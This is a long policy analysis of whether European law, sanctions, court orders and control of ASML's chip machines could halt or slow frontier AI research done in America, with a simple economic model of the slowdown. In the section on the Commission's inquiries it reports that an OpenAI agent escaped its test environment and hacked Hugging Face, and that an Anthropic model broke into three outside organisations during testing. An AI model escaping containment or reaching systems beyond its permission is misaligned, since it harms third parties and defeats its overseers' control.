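European law can reach AI research in America only indirectly. The EU can set conditions for companies that sell AI models in Europe and fine those that break them, but its AI Act largely excludes research on unreleased models. European governments can give European companies orders about machines those companies own outside Europe, and the Netherlands could cut off equipment that chipmakers need. None of these measures would reliably stop a group of agents in Texas within days.

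### Foreign developers under the AI Act

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are established. A developer in San Francisco that sells a business in Lyon access to its model therefore has duties under the Act, even if it trained the model in Texas and runs it there. Providing access for free also counts if it is part of a commercial activity.

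The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that Mistral Large 4 probably passed. Article 55 requires the developer to test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Because these risks include those that "may stem from the development" of the model, as well as from its sale or use, the Commission has a reason to ask what happens inside a laboratory before release.

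Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Act's preamble notes that companies plan large training runs in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass it. The Commission might therefore hear about a large American run during training, provided the developer intends to sell the model in Europe.

### Exclusions for research and testing

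Several provisions, however, limit the Act's reach over research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

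Article 2(8) does not exempt tests in real-world conditions, so the Act can apply to them. The definition of such a test implies that somebody deliberately takes an AI system out of the laboratory to gather data. An agent that escapes by accident does not fit that definition well, even though it also ends up in the real world.

The Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package was mainly meant to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. It would not change the research exclusions or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

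### A model used only inside an American laboratory

If a laboratory in California builds a model and uses it only to run experiments, the model is almost certainly outside the Act under the wording of Article 2, because the laboratory has not placed it on the EU market.

The best argument for covering such research comes from recital 97, a paragraph of the preamble. According to the recital, the duties should not apply to a company's own model if it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". Read alone, that sentence could cover a powerful model used only inside the company. But the recital then repeats that models used only for research before release are outside the definition. The EU's Court of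 Justice has also held many times that a recital cannot override the articles of a law.

The Commission has more room to act when the internal model is connected to a product. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as being on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service it provides to others. A laboratory might, for example, use an unreleased model to filter every request to its public chatbot. It is harder to say whether a model that writes the training code for next year's chatbot is "essential" to that chatbot, and the laboratory would argue that this use is only research.

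The same guidelines support a stronger argument. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and counts everything the developer later builds from that run as the same model. Laboratories often make several versions from one run. If a company sold a cautious version in Europe and kept a more capable one for its own researchers, the Commission could argue that the two were one model, already on the market. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could avoid the argument by pre-training its research model separately.

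| Model | Does the AI Act apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model sold to EU customers from American servers | Yes | The developer has placed it on the EU market |
| A new model in testing, which the company plans to sell in the EU | Disputed until release | Article 2(8) excludes testing, but Article 55 covers risks from development |
| An internal version made from the same pre-training run as a model on sale | Arguably | The Commission's guidelines treat both as one model |
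| An internal model that a public service cannot work without | Probably | The Commission's guidelines treat it as on the market |
| A separate model used only for research in California | Almost certainly not | Nobody has placed it on the EU market |

The last row matters most for automated AI research. A company could spend a year using a model of that kind to automate its research while selling only weaker models in Europe. The Act would give the Commission authority over those weaker models.

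### What the Commission can order

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start by demanding documents. It can then evaluate a model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints, if the documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model and its source code.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures all concern a model within the Act's scope. The Commission could argue that pausing further training would reduce the risk of a model already on sale, but Article 93 does not mention stopping research. A company that had to withdraw a model from Europe would not have to switch it off in California.

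Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, which is about twice the rough cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run but far less than the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026.

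The calculation also uses turnover from the previous financial year, which favours companies that grow quickly. If a company's turnover has quadrupled since then, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is 0.75% of this year's.

The Commission can collect a fine from property and bank accounts in the EU. It would have trouble collecting one in the United States, where courts generally do not enforce other countries' penalties. All the large American developers have EU customers and subsidiaries, so they have a reason to pay, at least while they want to keep selling in the EU.

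These procedures are slow for an emergency. The Commission opened its first formal case under its law on online platforms, against X, in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. An emergency regulation under Article 122 of the EU treaty could ban a company's products much faster, but the company would still change its research only if it cared enough about the European market.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

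Two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026 have begun to test how far the Act applies to work inside a laboratory. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test.

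Both laboratories had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

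That question is about how a laboratory runs its tests, and those tests may take place entirely in America. The Commission is therefore already using access to the European market to get information about work abroad, whether or not it could order that work to stop.

Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could follow in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said officials had only sent requests for information and were still assessing the replies. So almost two months after the requests became public, the Commission had not decided whether to open a case.

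The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, even though the Act exempts research. This legal theory fits the wording of Article 55, which includes risks from development, and it works best for a model that was already on sale in the EU when the test went wrong. Lawyers who doubt it rely on Article 2(8), because both incidents happened during testing.

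The Commission also asked whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU. An EU victim would strengthen the Commission's case politically and help it show a risk "at Union level", which Article 55 requires. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office, but its headquarters are in New York, so it may be unclear whether it counts as based in the EU.

A win for the Commission would establish that European regulators can examine safety inside American laboratories, at least for models sold in the EU. It could also lead to better containment of agents during tests. The Commission would still have no power to halt automated research, because the likely penalties are fines and limits on sales.

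### The British clause on AI agents

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to the Commons on 12 October 2026, Narayan (2026) said that ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could protect against AI systems that escape control, for example through the reporting of near misses. The government tabled an amendment a week later, and the Lords agreed a clause on "loss of oversight or control of an AI agent" on 26 October.

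Accounts of the clause differ. Smith, writing in UnHerd two days before the vote, described it as a broad power over foreign developers, backed by penalties, and objected that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it. The government called it narrow in a factsheet of 3 November. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as finding out how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, and reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

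Smith's argument depends on the Bill's rules for critical suppliers. According to the UK government, regulators will be able to designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services, and those suppliers would then have to meet cyber security requirements. Smith argues that if an electricity company used an American model to run part of its network, the model and its developer could both fall within the Bill. This reasoning applies wherever the developer has its offices, so she has a point that the Bill could reach developers abroad.

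A British customer is still necessary. In the Bill as introduced, a critical supplier had to provide goods or services directly to a regulated organisation, and a failure had to be capable of seriously affecting the economy or daily life. An AI company that sold the electricity company access to its model might qualify. It is much less clear that a Chinese developer would qualify because the electricity company had downloaded its open weights, as Smith suggests. The developer might not know about the download.

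A California laboratory that uses a model only for its own research isn't supplying it to anyone in Britain. The supplier rules would therefore not reach that model unless the company was already a critical supplier through another product and ministers wrote regulations broad enough to require information about its internal work. Even then, Smith describes powers to inspect developers and require tests, not a power to stop their research. The clause is good evidence that Britain wants information from foreign developers, but it gives little reason to think Britain could halt their research at home.

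Ministers would also have to write the secondary legislation before much of this had any effect.

### Delayed releases and the limits of market pressure

Companies can respond to European rules by selling less in Europe. Smith cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Delays to frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which found that companies delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

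Smith blames regulatory friction, but the British figure makes the cause less clear. The UK has no AI Act, yet companies still held back 7% of releases there. Some may treat Europe as one region when they plan a launch, and Britain has kept a version of the EU's data protection law. The AI Act therefore cannot explain every European delay. Companies still released around nine in ten models in the EU without delay, so they seem to value the market.

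The study measures what Europeans could use, and the developer of a model that reaches Europe three months late may have been using it in California the whole time. Delays caused by regulation harm European businesses, including those that need the newest models to find flaws in their software before attackers do. The delays would reduce research in America only if lost sales left the developer with less money for it.

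European rules sometimes change what companies do worldwide. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". For example, a manufacturer that must meet a strict EU standard may find it cheaper to make one product for everybody. The effect is strongest when a company cannot easily separate its European business from the rest. AI developers can separate theirs by blocking access from EU addresses or changing a licence. In 2024, Meta's licence for its new Llama models that could interpret images excluded users based in the EU.

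Separating research from sales is even easier. A developer banned from selling in the EU would free the chips it used to serve customers there, and could use some of them to run its research agents. The gain would be small, since Anthropic uses less than a third of its compute budget to serve customers worldwide, but it would work against the purpose of the ban. A longer ban would hurt the developer more, because investors would expect less revenue and might lend less for new data centres.

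A company that expected to lose the AI race if it stopped its research would probably give up its European sales instead. But if a company was already unsure whether its research was safe, the threat of losing those sales might persuade it to pause for a few weeks, particularly if its competitors faced the same threat.

### Court rulings on orders about work abroad

A government can also order a person or company within its reach to make something happen abroad. Ordering a researcher in London to stop directing agents in Texas raises few difficulties, because the researcher is working in London. An order to hand over files from a cluster in Texas, or to shut the cluster down, raises more difficulties.

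The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *KBR v Serious Fraud Office* in 2021. The Serious Fraud Office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, a Houston engineering company, for suspected bribery. When officers of the American parent came to London for a meeting in 2017, investigators handed one of them a notice demanding documents that the parent held abroad. The High Court upheld the notice because it thought the parent had a sufficient connection with the UK.

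The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. British courts presume that Parliament does not intend its laws to govern what foreigners do abroad, unless the statute shows otherwise. The court held that the statute did not extend to KBR's parent, which had no fixed place of business in the UK and did not do business there. The visit to London made no difference. The court accepted, however, that the same power could reach documents that British companies held overseas.

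An official who served an emergency order on a Californian executive at Heathrow could have the same problem. The order might bind the executive while in Britain, but serving it there would not by itself bind the company in California. Regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act would be especially open to this objection because of their territorial limits.

Parliament can apply a law to conduct abroad if it says so clearly. The Bribery Act 2010 covers bribes that British nationals and residents pay anywhere in the world, and it can make a foreign company liable if it does part of its business in the UK. A new Act could similarly forbid British citizens to direct automated AI research abroad. Police could enforce the ban only against citizens who returned to the UK, unless the United States agreed to extradite them.

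In January 2024 the Court of Appeal read a different statute more broadly. The Competition and Markets Authority, investigating a suspected cartel over the recycling of old cars, had demanded documents from BMW and Volkswagen in Germany. The court decided that the companies had to comply. It reasoned that competition law applies to an "undertaking", which can include a parent and its subsidiaries as one economic unit, and that foreign companies could otherwise damage British markets while keeping the evidence abroad.

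Someone drafting an AI law could copy this approach and address the whole corporate group, so that an order would cover Alphabet as well as DeepMind Technologies Limited. If managers in California ignored the order, the British authorities could fine the group or take its property in the UK.

EU judges have been similarly cautious when a law does not specify where it applies. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had ordered Google to remove certain links from its search results worldwide, to protect people's right to be forgotten. Google removed them only from its European sites and offered to hide them from users in the country concerned, so the authority fined it €100,000.

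In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law required Google to remove the links from all the EU versions of its search engine, but not from those for other countries. The judges noted that many countries do not recognise the right, or balance it differently against freedom of information. They found no sign that EU legislators had chosen to impose their own balance on the rest of the world. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine the following year.

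In the same judgment, the Court of Justice said that national authorities could still order removal worldwide if their own law allowed it and they had weighed the rights involved. Nine days later, it ruled in an Austrian politician's case against Facebook's Irish subsidiary. It held that the EU's e-commerce law did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering the worldwide removal of a defamatory post, as long as the court respected international law.

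Both internet cases concerned actions that the companies could take remotely from Europe or America. Stopping a research project is technically just as easy, so the main difference would be the company's willingness to comply. A search company loses little by removing a link, whereas a laboratory that stops its research gives up the work it is competing on, and the American government may be telling it to continue.

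### European companies with chips abroad

European governments have much more power over companies whose leaders work in Europe, such as Mistral and Ineffable Intelligence. A French order to Mistral's leaders could cover an experiment on a cluster in Sweden or the United States, as well as one in France.

The companies that own chips could matter more. London-based Nscale plans to put most of its chips outside the UK, including roughly 104,000 Nvidia GB300 chips that it agreed in October 2025 to install in Texas for Microsoft. Once running, the Texas chips would amount to more than 260,000 H100-equivalents, about eight times the compute at Sines. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, also has data centres in the United States.

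A British Act could require Nscale's directors to shut down the chips in Texas, as long as Parliament stated explicitly that the Act applied abroad. The directors are subject to British law, and Nscale could lose its British property if they disobeyed. This is probably the most direct way for a European government to switch off a large amount of compute in America.

A British order to shut down the chips might not work for long. Nscale probably holds its American assets through a local subsidiary with its own managers, and Microsoft could ask a Texas court to order them to keep the chips running. Lenders or the landlord might have contractual rights to take over the site. If the US government wanted the research to continue, American law would protect managers who ignored the British order. The chips might be off for a few hours or days while lawyers argued, and customers would then avoid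 European owners.

Sanctions would apply the same idea to a whole laboratory. British sanctions bind British citizens and companies anywhere in the world, and EU sanctions similarly bind EU citizens and companies. If a government put an American laboratory on a sanctions list, Nscale could not rent chips to it, European engineers could not work for it and European banks could not handle its money. But EU sanctions normally need the agreement of all 27 governments, and it is hard to imagine them treating a major American company like a Russian arms manufacturer unless something terrible had already happened.

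### ASML's machines

Europe's strongest hold over the world's compute is ASML, a company based in Veldhoven, in the southern Netherlands. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon. Manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan need these machines to make the most advanced AI chips. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024. German companies supply essential parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf.

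The Dutch government controls exports of ASML's advanced machines. It has never allowed the company to ship an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences for some older models. It could in principle refuse licences for Taiwan or South Korea as well. It would probably have to change the rules before it could block exports to the United States, because a general EU authorisation covers many sensitive goods sent to close allies.

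Stopping deliveries would have almost no effect in the first months. Engineers need months to assemble and test a new EUV machine. A wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, then spends roughly three or four months in the factory. The chips must still be packaged, assembled into servers and installed in a data centre. If ASML failed to ship a machine in January 2027, the effect on the supply of working AI chips might therefore appear only around the end of that year. Meanwhile, the factories would keep producing chips on the machines they had.

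Withdrawing service would take effect sooner. EUV machines need spare parts, software and frequent maintenance by ASML's engineers, many of whom work beside the machines in Taiwan and South Korea. Without this support, factories would use up their spares and more machines would stand idle, probably over weeks or months. A remote shutdown could be faster still. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the machines this way if China invaded Taiwan. But ASML would have to cooperate, and chips that had already left the lithography machines would continue through the factory.

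Even a complete cut-off would do little at first. Europe 2031 estimates that world AI capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, which is a factor of 2.2^0.5, or about 1.48, in six months. If chips already in production kept arriving at the normal pace for six months after the order and then stopped altogether, the laboratories would have about 48% more compute than on the day of the order. Installed chips last for years, so research agents could go on using them.

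The cut-off would matter more over two or three years. Without it, capacity would grow almost fivefold in two years at the same rate. Halting the supply of machines could therefore greatly slow the growth of compute, and the threat of doing so might help Europe bargain for an international agreement. But a halt would be far too slow a response to a warning that a dangerous research programme will start next week.

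It would also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI research. TSMC uses the same machines to make chips for phones, laptops and servers, and ASML cannot prevent a machine from being used for AI chips while leaving it usable for others. Refusing service only to the lines that make AI chips would be less destructive, but manufacturers could move AI chip production to other lines.

### Retaliation

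Chip controls can provoke quick retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories within days, and European carmakers soon warned they would run out of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a dispute over ASML would involve much larger losses.

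The United States has already threatened Europe over weaker measures than a research ban. In August 2025 President Trump said he would restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. In December, after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in return.

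Such threats affect both ASML and the market pressure described above. If the Commission removed the leading American models from sale, the US government could restrict the chips that European data centres need, or American cloud companies could stop serving European customers. Europe has few substitutes for either, and many public services run on American clouds.

The American government also has direct leverage over ASML, because the company develops and makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, at a subsidiary it bought in 2013. If the Dutch government stopped deliveries to American allies, the American government could order the subsidiary to stop sending light sources to the Netherlands. ASML would then have trouble building EUV machines for any customer.

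## How much would a halt in Europe slow AI research worldwide?

If every frontier AI laboratory and AI data centre in the EU and the UK stopped work, research worldwide would probably slow by 4% to 9% during the halt. A six-week halt would delay research by two to four days. These figures come from a simple model with uncertain inputs, and they assume that nobody moves any work out of Europe. Companies would move much of it, so the real effect would probably be smaller, unless the people in Europe are unusually hard to replace.

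### Moving computing work

An interrupted training run can restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. To continue the run outside Europe, engineers would have to find free chips there, copy over the checkpoint and the training data, and start the program again. A checkpoint for a trillion-parameter model might take up 10 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. At the same speed, 100 terabytes of training data would take a little over two hours. A company that already keeps copies at the new site can skip this step.

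Adapting the code can take longer. If the new site has the same Nvidia chips, engineers may need only a few hours. Google's and Amazon's own chips need different low-level software, so a laboratory that had never used them could spend weeks adapting its code. Most of the large American laboratories already use several kinds of chip.

Ordinary cloud services can move to another region automatically. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that operators build them to survive the loss of a site by redirecting traffic and restarting the software elsewhere. Research agents resemble these services and could move almost as fast. A large training run is harder to move because it needs thousands of chips on one fast network, and few sites have that many free.

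Past emergencies show how much preparation matters. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVHcloud's data centres in Strasbourg, and the company switched off the others on the site. Customers with copies elsewhere could restart quickly. Facepunch Studios, which makes the video game Rust, had no copies of the data on its European game servers and lost it permanently. In 2022 Ukraine's largest bank, PrivatBank, moved about 270 applications and four petabytes of data to Amazon data centres abroad, which Amazon says took less than 45 days.

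A frontier laboratory is much better prepared than PrivatBank was because it already works across many sites. But there is no public record of a laboratory moving its research out of a country at short notice, so an estimate that the computing work could move within hours or days is inferred from how cloud systems operate.

The owner could move the chips elsewhere only with some warning. In December 2022, a small crew working for Elon Musk removed more than 700 racks of Twitter's servers from a building in Sacramento in three days, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Modern AI racks are harder to move because they are heavier and have liquid cooling, and nobody could remove them once officers controlled the building.

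### Spare chips elsewhere

Moving a job abroad does not replace the European chips it ran on. If all the chips abroad are busy, the job has to displace another one. Europe 2031 notes that chip production is already close to its limits, so few chips are likely to be idle.

Laboratories have some slack in their compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might divide its compute, with 64% going to research on making models more capable, 19% to serving customers and 7% idle. The company could not use all of the idle part, because it includes spare and broken machines and new racks not yet in service. The split is only an illustration, but it suggests that a laboratory with a few per cent of its chips in Europe could absorb their loss by postponing its least valuable experiments or slowing its service to customers.

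New chips would also make up for the lost capacity. On the upper estimate, the EU and the UK host 3.4% of the world's compute. If world capacity keeps growing 2.2-fold a year, losing that share permanently would put the world's stock of compute about 16 days behind where it would have been.

### Moving people

A halt order would presumably ban work from home, so researchers would have to leave the country to continue. They could then work from almost anywhere with a laptop and remote access. Google sent its European staff home in March 2020, and DeepMind's team worked on AlphaFold2 through the lockdown. DeepMind won an international protein-prediction contest with it that November.

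Some researchers could be in Zurich the same evening, but a permanent move takes much longer. An American company that wants to bring in an employee from a foreign office normally has to petition the US immigration service. Even with a fast-track fee, the decision can take 15 working days, and the employee may then need an interview at an embassy. Families and leases add to the delay. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, closed its Russian offices after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and took months to relocate hundreds of staff.

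Kavukcuoglu's move from London to California is poor evidence of how fast a company could relocate staff in an emergency, because there was no emergency at the time. The Straits Times also reported that some London staff were leaving during the summer's changes, but departures to other employers do not show how fast a company could relocate a whole team.

The colleagues in California who took over would have the code and experiment records, but in the first weeks they might not know why an approach had failed or which of two odd results mattered. Nobody knows how long such a handover takes at a frontier laboratory.

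### A simple model of research

Economists often describe research as something that an organisation produces from several inputs. A common version with two inputs is:

R = C^a × L^(1−a)

R is the amount of effective research per day. C is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, which includes people and AI agents. All three are relative to their present level, so each equals 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly research depends on compute. R falls by about a% if C falls by 1%, and by about (1 − a)% if L falls by 1%. Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic has the same form, with a = 0.45.

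One way to estimate *a* is from company spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, each input's share of the budget equals its weight. If an extra dollar bought more research when spent on chips than on salaries, the company would shift money to chips until the two bought the same amount. The paper cites an older estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the rest was compute, *a* would be about 0.67.

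That estimate dates from 2024, and spending on compute has since grown very quickly, so *a* may now be higher. The boundary between labour and compute is also less clear than it was, because some chips now run coding agents that do work people used to do. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

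*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one might do research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 3.5^0.51 is about 1.9, this corresponds to a weight, a, of roughly 0.5. The extra compute in this comparison runs AI researchers as well as experiments, so it is not a clean measure of a. Still, 0.5 is a reasonable middle value, and 0.45 to 0.67 is a reasonable range.

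### Can labour replace compute?

The formula assumes that labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute, for instance when researchers design experiments that need less compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how much compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, the formula is correct. If it is above 1, companies can swap labour and compute more easily than the formula implies. If it is near 0, they can barely swap them, and the scarcer input limits the speed of research.

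Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at 2.58, which means that one can easily replace the other. But frontier models keep getting larger, so an experiment close to full scale needs more compute every year. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

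The data cannot show which is right. There were only 27 observations, the staff counts included people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in their 2026 paper.

The disagreement over the elasticity matters less for small losses of compute than when a laboratory loses a large part of its staff. Unless the elasticity is close to zero, losing a few per cent of the chips slows research by about *a* times that percentage.

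### Three cases

In the first case, the world loses all the AI compute in the EU and the UK, taken as 3.4% of the total, and no people. With a = 0.5:

R = 0.966^0.5 = 0.983

A halt in Europe would slow AI research worldwide by about 1.7%. This assumes that European chips do the same mix of work as chips elsewhere. If a larger share of them is used to serve customers, as seems likely, the slowdown would be smaller.

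In the second case, a single laboratory loses a third of its researchers and keeps all its chips:

R = (2/3)^0.5 = 0.816

The laboratory slows by about 18%. With Whitfill and Wu's elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and equal weights on compute and labour, it would slow by 17%, so easy substitution hardly changes the result. If substitution were impossible, a laboratory short of people would slow by a third, while one short of chips might not slow at all, because the remaining staff could still keep every chip busy.

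The third case is the same laboratory after AI agents have taken over most of the labour. Suppose agents do 80% of it and people 20%. Losing a third of the people now removes only 6.7% of the labour:

R = 0.933^0.5 = 0.966

The slowdown falls to 3.4%, less than a fifth of the earlier figure. No laboratory is known to have reached this point; AI led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August. The calculation also assumes that agents and people can do each other's jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do, and treats the tasks as complements, so that falling behind on one holds up the others. If people in London were doing the tasks that agents cannot, losing those people would slow research by more than 3.4%.

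Automation increases the effect of losing compute, because agents run on chips and losing chips also removes labour. If agents do 80% of the labour, losing 3.4% of compute slows research by about 3.1% instead of 1.7%. As research becomes more automated, stopping European researchers would slow it less and shutting down European compute would slow it more, though Europe has little of the world's compute.

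### The real figure for Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, the laboratory that a British halt would affect most, has 1,000 to 2,000 staff in the UK. The company publishes no worldwide total, but press reports in 2025 gave figures of around 6,000, so the UK share of its staff would be roughly 17% to 33%.

A campaign to unionise staff gives some support to the lower figure. According to FutureSearch, about 300 people in London backed the campaign, and the union could represent up to 1,000 if Google recognised it. A bargaining unit may leave out managers and others, so the full workforce could well be larger.

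With a = 0.5, DeepMind would slow by 9% to 18% if it lost 17% to 33% of its labour. The true figure depends on how many of the London staff are researchers. The table shows how the results change with a. The 80% figure for agents is an assumption.

| Weight on compute (a) | World loses 3.4% of compute | Laboratory loses a sixth of its researchers | Laboratory loses a third of its researchers | It loses a third, but agents do 80% of the labour |
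|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 12% | 25% | 4.7% |
| 0.45 | 1.5% | 9.5% | 20% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 8.7% | 18% | 3.4% |
| 0.67 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 13% | 2.3% |

London's share could rise or fall. FutureSearch's central forecast is that DeepMind's UK headcount will be about 9% higher in 2027 than in 2025, with a 25% to 30% chance that it will shrink. On 24 November Google announced that it plans to buy 6 Pancras Square, one of its buildings in King's Cross (Alessi 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*). This makes it unlikely that Google is about to empty its London offices, but it doesn't show who will work there.

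### All of Europe at once

A halt in Europe would slow DeepMind more than it would slow AI research worldwide, because Anthropic and OpenAI would continue with nearly all their staff. A rough estimate of the worldwide effect can start from the 20,900 people whom Zeki Data counted in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. The comparable figure for the EU and the UK is at most about 2,800 people, equal to 13% of that total: 2,000 at DeepMind, 90 known researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI in London, and 720 at Mistral and Google's Paris centre.

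If a halt removed 13% of the labour and 3.4% of the compute, the formula with a = 0.5 gives a slowdown of 8.5%. If half of those 2,800 people do no frontier research, and Europe has only 2.1% of world compute, the slowdown is a little over 4%. Over six weeks, the halt would set research back by 3.6 days in the first case and 1.9 days in the second.

Both estimates could be too high. Zeki's ten companies do not employ all the world's AI researchers, so Europe's share of the worldwide total is smaller. Whitfill and Wu's model also allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If they do, losing some of them reduces progress by less than it reduces effort. If AI agents already did 80% of the labour everywhere, the higher estimate would fall from 8.5% to 4.4%.

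A three-day setback would not necessarily grow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-unit improvement in an index of AI capabilities has recently raised research productivity by about 9%, and that the gain would have to be 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. Even above that threshold, progress would follow much the same path, three days late.

### Anthropic's delay and the AI Futures Project

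A recent delay at Anthropic is a useful comparison for a halt in Europe. On 30 November, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this delay postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the forecasting model underestimates the effect, but only slightly.

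The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. While the large run waits, researchers and agents keep looking for better methods on the models they have. When pretraining starts, it can use everything they found, so the new model may be better than the one they would have trained in November. annawang (2026) calls this stock of untried improvements an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Laboratories can also improve models after pretraining, for example with reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss such advances as a weakness of any limit on pretraining alone.

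Restrictions on the research itself have larger effects in the same model. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their agreement with Lifland shows that the calculation is repeatable but is not evidence that the model is right, because both used the same one.

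Larsen and Dean estimate that a measure closer to a halt, limiting capabilities research to 15% of each company's compute from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so the limit would remove about three-quarters of that compute. A European halt would remove at most 3.4%.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a very different view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who considers his company's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His assessment and Lifland's can both be correct, because Amodei is describing Anthropic's place in the race and Lifland the date when someone reaches dangerous capabilities. A European halt could likewise put Mistral months behind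 its competitors while barely slowing the frontier.

Unlike Anthropic's delay, a halt in Europe would stop research as well as training, so the researchers affected could not legally spend the time developing new ideas. But most of the world's researchers are elsewhere and would keep working, so the overhang would build up outside Europe.

### Reasons to halt anyway

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge as a limitation of their model. But a few people may understand a part of the system that nobody else does. OpenAI says its London researchers will be responsible for key components of its models, and if one of those components failed during a halt, the company might lose weeks.

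Google's recent experience suggests that laboratories cope with such losses better than expected. Three of Gemini's technical leaders left between June and August, and Google still released Gemini 4 models in the autumn. But those models may have owed a lot to work the three did before leaving, and losing three leaders is easier to manage than losing 1,000 staff overnight.

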